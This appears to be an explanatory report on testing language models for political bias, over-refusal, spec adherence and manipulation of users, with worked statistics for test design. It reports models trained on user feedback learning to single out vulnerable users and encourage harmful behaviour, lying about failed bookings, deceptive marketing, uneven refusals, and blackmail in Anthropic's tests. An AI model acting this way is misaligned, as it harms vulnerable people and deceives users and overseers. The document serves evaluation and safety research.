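*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for political bias with matched requests. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote a strong critique of Christianity but refused to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead. The researchers scored models on whether they treated both sides alike and whether they gave real help. Using both scores matters because a model can look fair by evading everyone's requests equally, or look helpful by writing slanted material for whichever side asks.

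Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a small model that anyone can download, on about 500 requests for each goal. Its score for even treatment rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. The best of the leading models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. The comparison favours the Qwen model because the researchers trained it to do well on these measures, but the gains carried over to tests not used in training. A developer could probably use the same method to reduce a partisan gap in how its assistant treats campaigns.

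### Training on what users like

A model can also learn to find persuadable people without being asked. Developers have an incentive to train on feedback from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up ratings, because it is free and reflects what customers enjoy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

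Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on conversations with simulated users. In one set, each user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and another model produced the user's rating. Most users rated sound advice highly. A minority, whose background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged them to give in. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards highly rated answers and away from poorly rated ones, then collected new conversations.

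Even when this minority made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background notes and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. In effect, it had learned to score people for susceptibility. The notes did not have to describe anyone as gullible, because other differences between the two groups also worked.

Harm that falls only on vulnerable users is easy to miss. If 2 percent of users were vulnerable and a model treated only them badly, 98 percent of its answers to randomly chosen users would be fine. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the trained model and the original. Tests of an assistant therefore need to include enough vulnerable people to report results for them separately.

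Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a travel-booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

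The study used simulated users and small models, so it shows what training on feedback can do but not how often this happens in real products. Reports on work with real users describe milder problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers rewarded a chatbot for the kinds of reply that users had given a "love" reaction. Users had often given this reaction to affectionate goodbyes, and when the developers gave it the most weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. A moderate weight limited the effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in a live product, reports that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers decided against training directly on such signals and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

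Training on sales or votes could be more dangerous than training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences, with instructions to stay truthful. Sales rose by 6.3 percent while deceptive marketing rose by 14 percent, and vote share rose by 4.9 percent while disinformation rose by 22.3 percent. A betting firm that trained a chatbot to maximise deposits might therefore end up exploiting its most vulnerable customers without building a contact list.

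### How closely models follow published rules

*SpecEval* audited models from six companies against three sets of published rules. It used one model to write 20 test requests for each rule and other models to judge the answers. When each company's model judged its own answers against that company's rules, Anthropic scored 82 percent, OpenAI 76 percent and Google 64 percent.

Twenty requests give only a rough score for any one rule. At GPT-4.1's average adherence rate of 79 percent on OpenAI's rules, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. GPT-4.1's weaker score on avoiding political manipulation is a reason to investigate further, but it is poor evidence of how often the model broke the rule. OpenAI has also released several generations of models since then.

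*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of 596 requests covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec. A grading model scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o followed the Spec in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. With fewer than three requests per clause on average, the test gives a broad picture of the Spec but can't show whether a model treats campaigns consistently. Guo and Wolfe left out adversarial requests and list longer conversations as a future addition.

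OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind rule changes and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, as it would if it had learned to react to the word "bet".

Models sometimes behave inconsistently because the rules themselves are flawed. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between two reasonable values. They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five models broke the Spec on 0.7 percent of the requests where their answers were similar and on 9.7 percent of those where their answers differed most.

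In some of these cases, no answer could have satisfied the whole Spec, because answering a risky request broke a safety rule and refusing it broke the instruction to assume the user has good intentions. A campaign's request for a list of persuadable voters creates much the same conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when rules conflict or leave gaps, the people and algorithms that rank answers for training must use their own discretion. Before training, a developer could look for such problems by giving several models the same borderline requests, then rewrite the rules wherever the answers diverge.

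The 80 percent agreement between OpenAI's Spec and public preferences does not measure whether models follow the Spec. Some of that agreement may also reflect the training of GPT-5 Thinking, the model OpenAI used to apply the Spec, rather than the Spec's wording. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should explain how they make models follow their specs and report how well it works. A useful report on contact-list requests would give results for each type of request, since an overall score of 87 percent could hide a rule that the model breaks half the time.

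### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's tests before the 2026 American midterms are the closest any developer has published to a test of this behaviour. Anthropic wrote 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 599 (99.8 percent).

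Including legitimate requests was a good choice, because a model that refused everything would have scored only 50 percent. But Anthropic gives no separate result for requests to select or score voters. If the test included any such requests, the right answers may since have changed, because Anthropic later dropped its ban on targeting individual voters.

A perfect score also leaves room for failures. Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of all such requests. The chance that it passes 600 independent requests is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

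p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005

A model that fails on 0.5 percent of requests would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. Only the 300 harmful requests test whether the model gives harmful help, and a model that fails on about 1 percent of such requests could still pass all 300.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. If a tester writes 60 requests in ten wordings each, a model that handles one wording of a request well will probably handle the others well too. In the extreme case, the 600 requests provide only as much evidence as 60, and a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5 percent.

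Anthropic also tested Claude in simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, such as creating fake personas. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent. Near-perfect results on the 600 single requests therefore don't guarantee near-perfect results elsewhere, though the longer conversations may not have caused the failures, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

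### A test for requests to find persuadable people

A better test would vary the features that should affect the answer, along with some that should not, and try them in every combination.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Vaccine calls, deposit-limit offers, betting bonuses, honest campaign leaflets, discouraging opponents from voting |
| Party (campaign requests only) | Democratic, Republican, not stated |
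| Unit of analysis | Large groups, named people |
| Data source | Details that people gave directly, traits inferred from their posts or purchases |
| Level of help | Explain the method, write code, analyse a file, write and send the messages |

The three non-political purposes give 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48 combinations. The two political ones also vary by party, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 96. That makes 144 combinations, or 1,440 requests if testers word each one in ten ways.

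Before running the test, people would write an answer key that states the most help the rules allow for each request. Giving more help would count as wrongful help, and giving less as over-refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules, so each company needs its own key. A second key from an independent panel would let testers compare companies and criticise a rule even when a model follows it perfectly. The key should mark requests where the rules are unclear, and testers should report those results separately.

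No single score can summarise the results, because a bad model could do perfectly on any one of them.

| Measure | Definition | Bad model that would score perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful help | Share of requests where the model gives more help than the key allows | Refuses everything |
| Over-refusal | Share of requests where it gives less | Helps with everything |
| Partisan gap | Difference in refusal rates between matched Democratic and Republican requests | Refuses everything |
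| Stability under rewording | Share of combinations where all ten wordings get the same level of help | Helps with everything |
| Openness | Share of incomplete answers that state what is missing | Refuses everything and says so |

Stability is a demanding standard. If a model handles each wording correctly 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will handle all ten wordings correctly for only about 60 percent of combinations (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

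*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) matched political requests with non-political ones of similar severity, so that differences in refusals would be less likely to reflect differences in harm. Testers could match the campaign and health requests in the same way. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put the same questions to models with and without an opening line such as "As a conservative Republican". A test of contact lists should likewise vary the user's politics separately from the candidate's, since a model may react to either.

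Testers need to check the quality of a model's work as well as count its refusals, because a model can agree to help and then do the job badly. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found models that never refused politically sensitive questions but gave heavily slanted answers. Testers can check for this using invented data with treatment effects they set themselves. They would give the model the same numbers twice, once with column headings for a vaccine programme and once with headings for a campaign. If the model produces a worse ranking for the campaign and doesn't explain why, it has withheld help without saying so.

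How testers score refusals can also hide a partisan gap. Suppose a model refuses half of one party's requests but otherwise serves both parties equally well. If testers score only the answers the model gives, the parties appear to get the same service. Counting each refusal as zero would make one party's score half the other's. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), five of the seven academic studies whose methods it adapted did not mention refusals. Testers should report the refusal rate alongside the quality of the answers the model gave.

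### How large a partisan gap has to be

Suppose a model refuses 12 percent of 300 Democratic requests and 18 percent of 300 Republican ones. If the two sets are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 300 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.029

The gap of 6 percentage points is therefore about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 25, so it is reasonable but far from conclusive evidence of unequal treatment. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 12 points. A tester who makes 25 such comparisons should expect about one gap this large by chance.

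Matched requests provide stronger evidence from the same number of answers. Imagine 300 pairs in which only the party differs:

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Model refuses both requests | 30 |
| Model refuses only the Republican request | 24 |
| Model refuses only the Democratic request | 6 |
| Model refuses neither | 240 |

The refusal rates are still 18 and 12 percent, but the model treated both requests the same way in 270 of the pairs. The other 30 split 24 to 6, when an unbiased model would split them about evenly. This gap is more than three standard errors, so luck is a much less likely explanation.

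Detecting smaller gaps requires much larger tests. With unmatched requests, a tester would need about 2,000 per party for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 12 and 15 percent. The full test described above has 320 per party, so it could miss a gap of that size, which would affect many campaigns if millions of people used the assistant.

### Graders that disagree

Having experts read every answer in a large test is too expensive, so researchers usually have AI models grade them. The graders often disagree. When Zhang and colleagues had three models check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's Spec, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37 percent and o3 36 percent. Each pair of models agreed on 68 to 77 percent of answers. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

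Graders can also apply a rule too literally. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm told models to give generic advice and acknowledge their lack of expertise. Graders in *SpecEval* therefore marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, though CPR might have saved the person's life. A grader could similarly misapply a rule against "targeting" and penalise a model for helping a clinic decide which families to call.

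*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that AI graders flagged political framing two to three times as often as people did. If a grader also judges one party's requests more harshly, the results will show a partisan gap that the tested model doesn't have. Testers can reduce this risk by replacing the parties' names with "Party A" and "Party B" before grading.

Even a good grader can distort the rate of a rare failure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful. A grader that catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless ones will flag 9 harmful answers and about 30 harmless ones. The reported failure rate would be about 3.9 percent, when the true rate is 1 percent. People should therefore check every flagged answer, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

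Testers should also check a grader before relying on it. Guo and Wolfe wrote sample answers, had people label each one as compliant or not, and compared those labels with the grader's decisions. Phan and colleagues used one company's model as the grader in training and another's in the final evaluation, so that a model that had only learned to score well with the training grader would be less likely to get a high final score.

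### Requests spread over many turns

A user might work towards a contact list over several messages, asking first for help cleaning a file, then for code that estimates treatment effects, and finally for a way to sort the results. Each request is ordinary, and the purpose may become clear only when the user asks for a message to send. Many honest projects develop in the same way, because analysts rarely start out knowing everything they will need.

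A test should include conversations that build up to a forbidden result over several steps, as well as single requests for it. If the rules forbid an assistant from ranking gamblers for a bonus, it should not produce the ranking in six steps either. Graders need to read the whole conversation and judge what the user has at the end, because the last answer may look harmless by itself. The test also needs equally long conversations with legitimate users, such as a health department, because a model that refused every long project would do well on the harmful conversations but fail these users.

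A low failure rate on single requests gives limited protection against a persistent user. If each new approach has a 2 percent chance of getting the model to comply, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries ten approaches has about an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18).

Training can't solve the problem when someone divides the work between separate conversations or different companies' assistants, because no single conversation contains the whole task. A developer can look for patterns across conversations in one account, but this means monitoring honest users too, and it misses work done elsewhere.

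Developers should keep some of the test requests secret and out of their training data, because a model trained on similar requests can pass the test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them.
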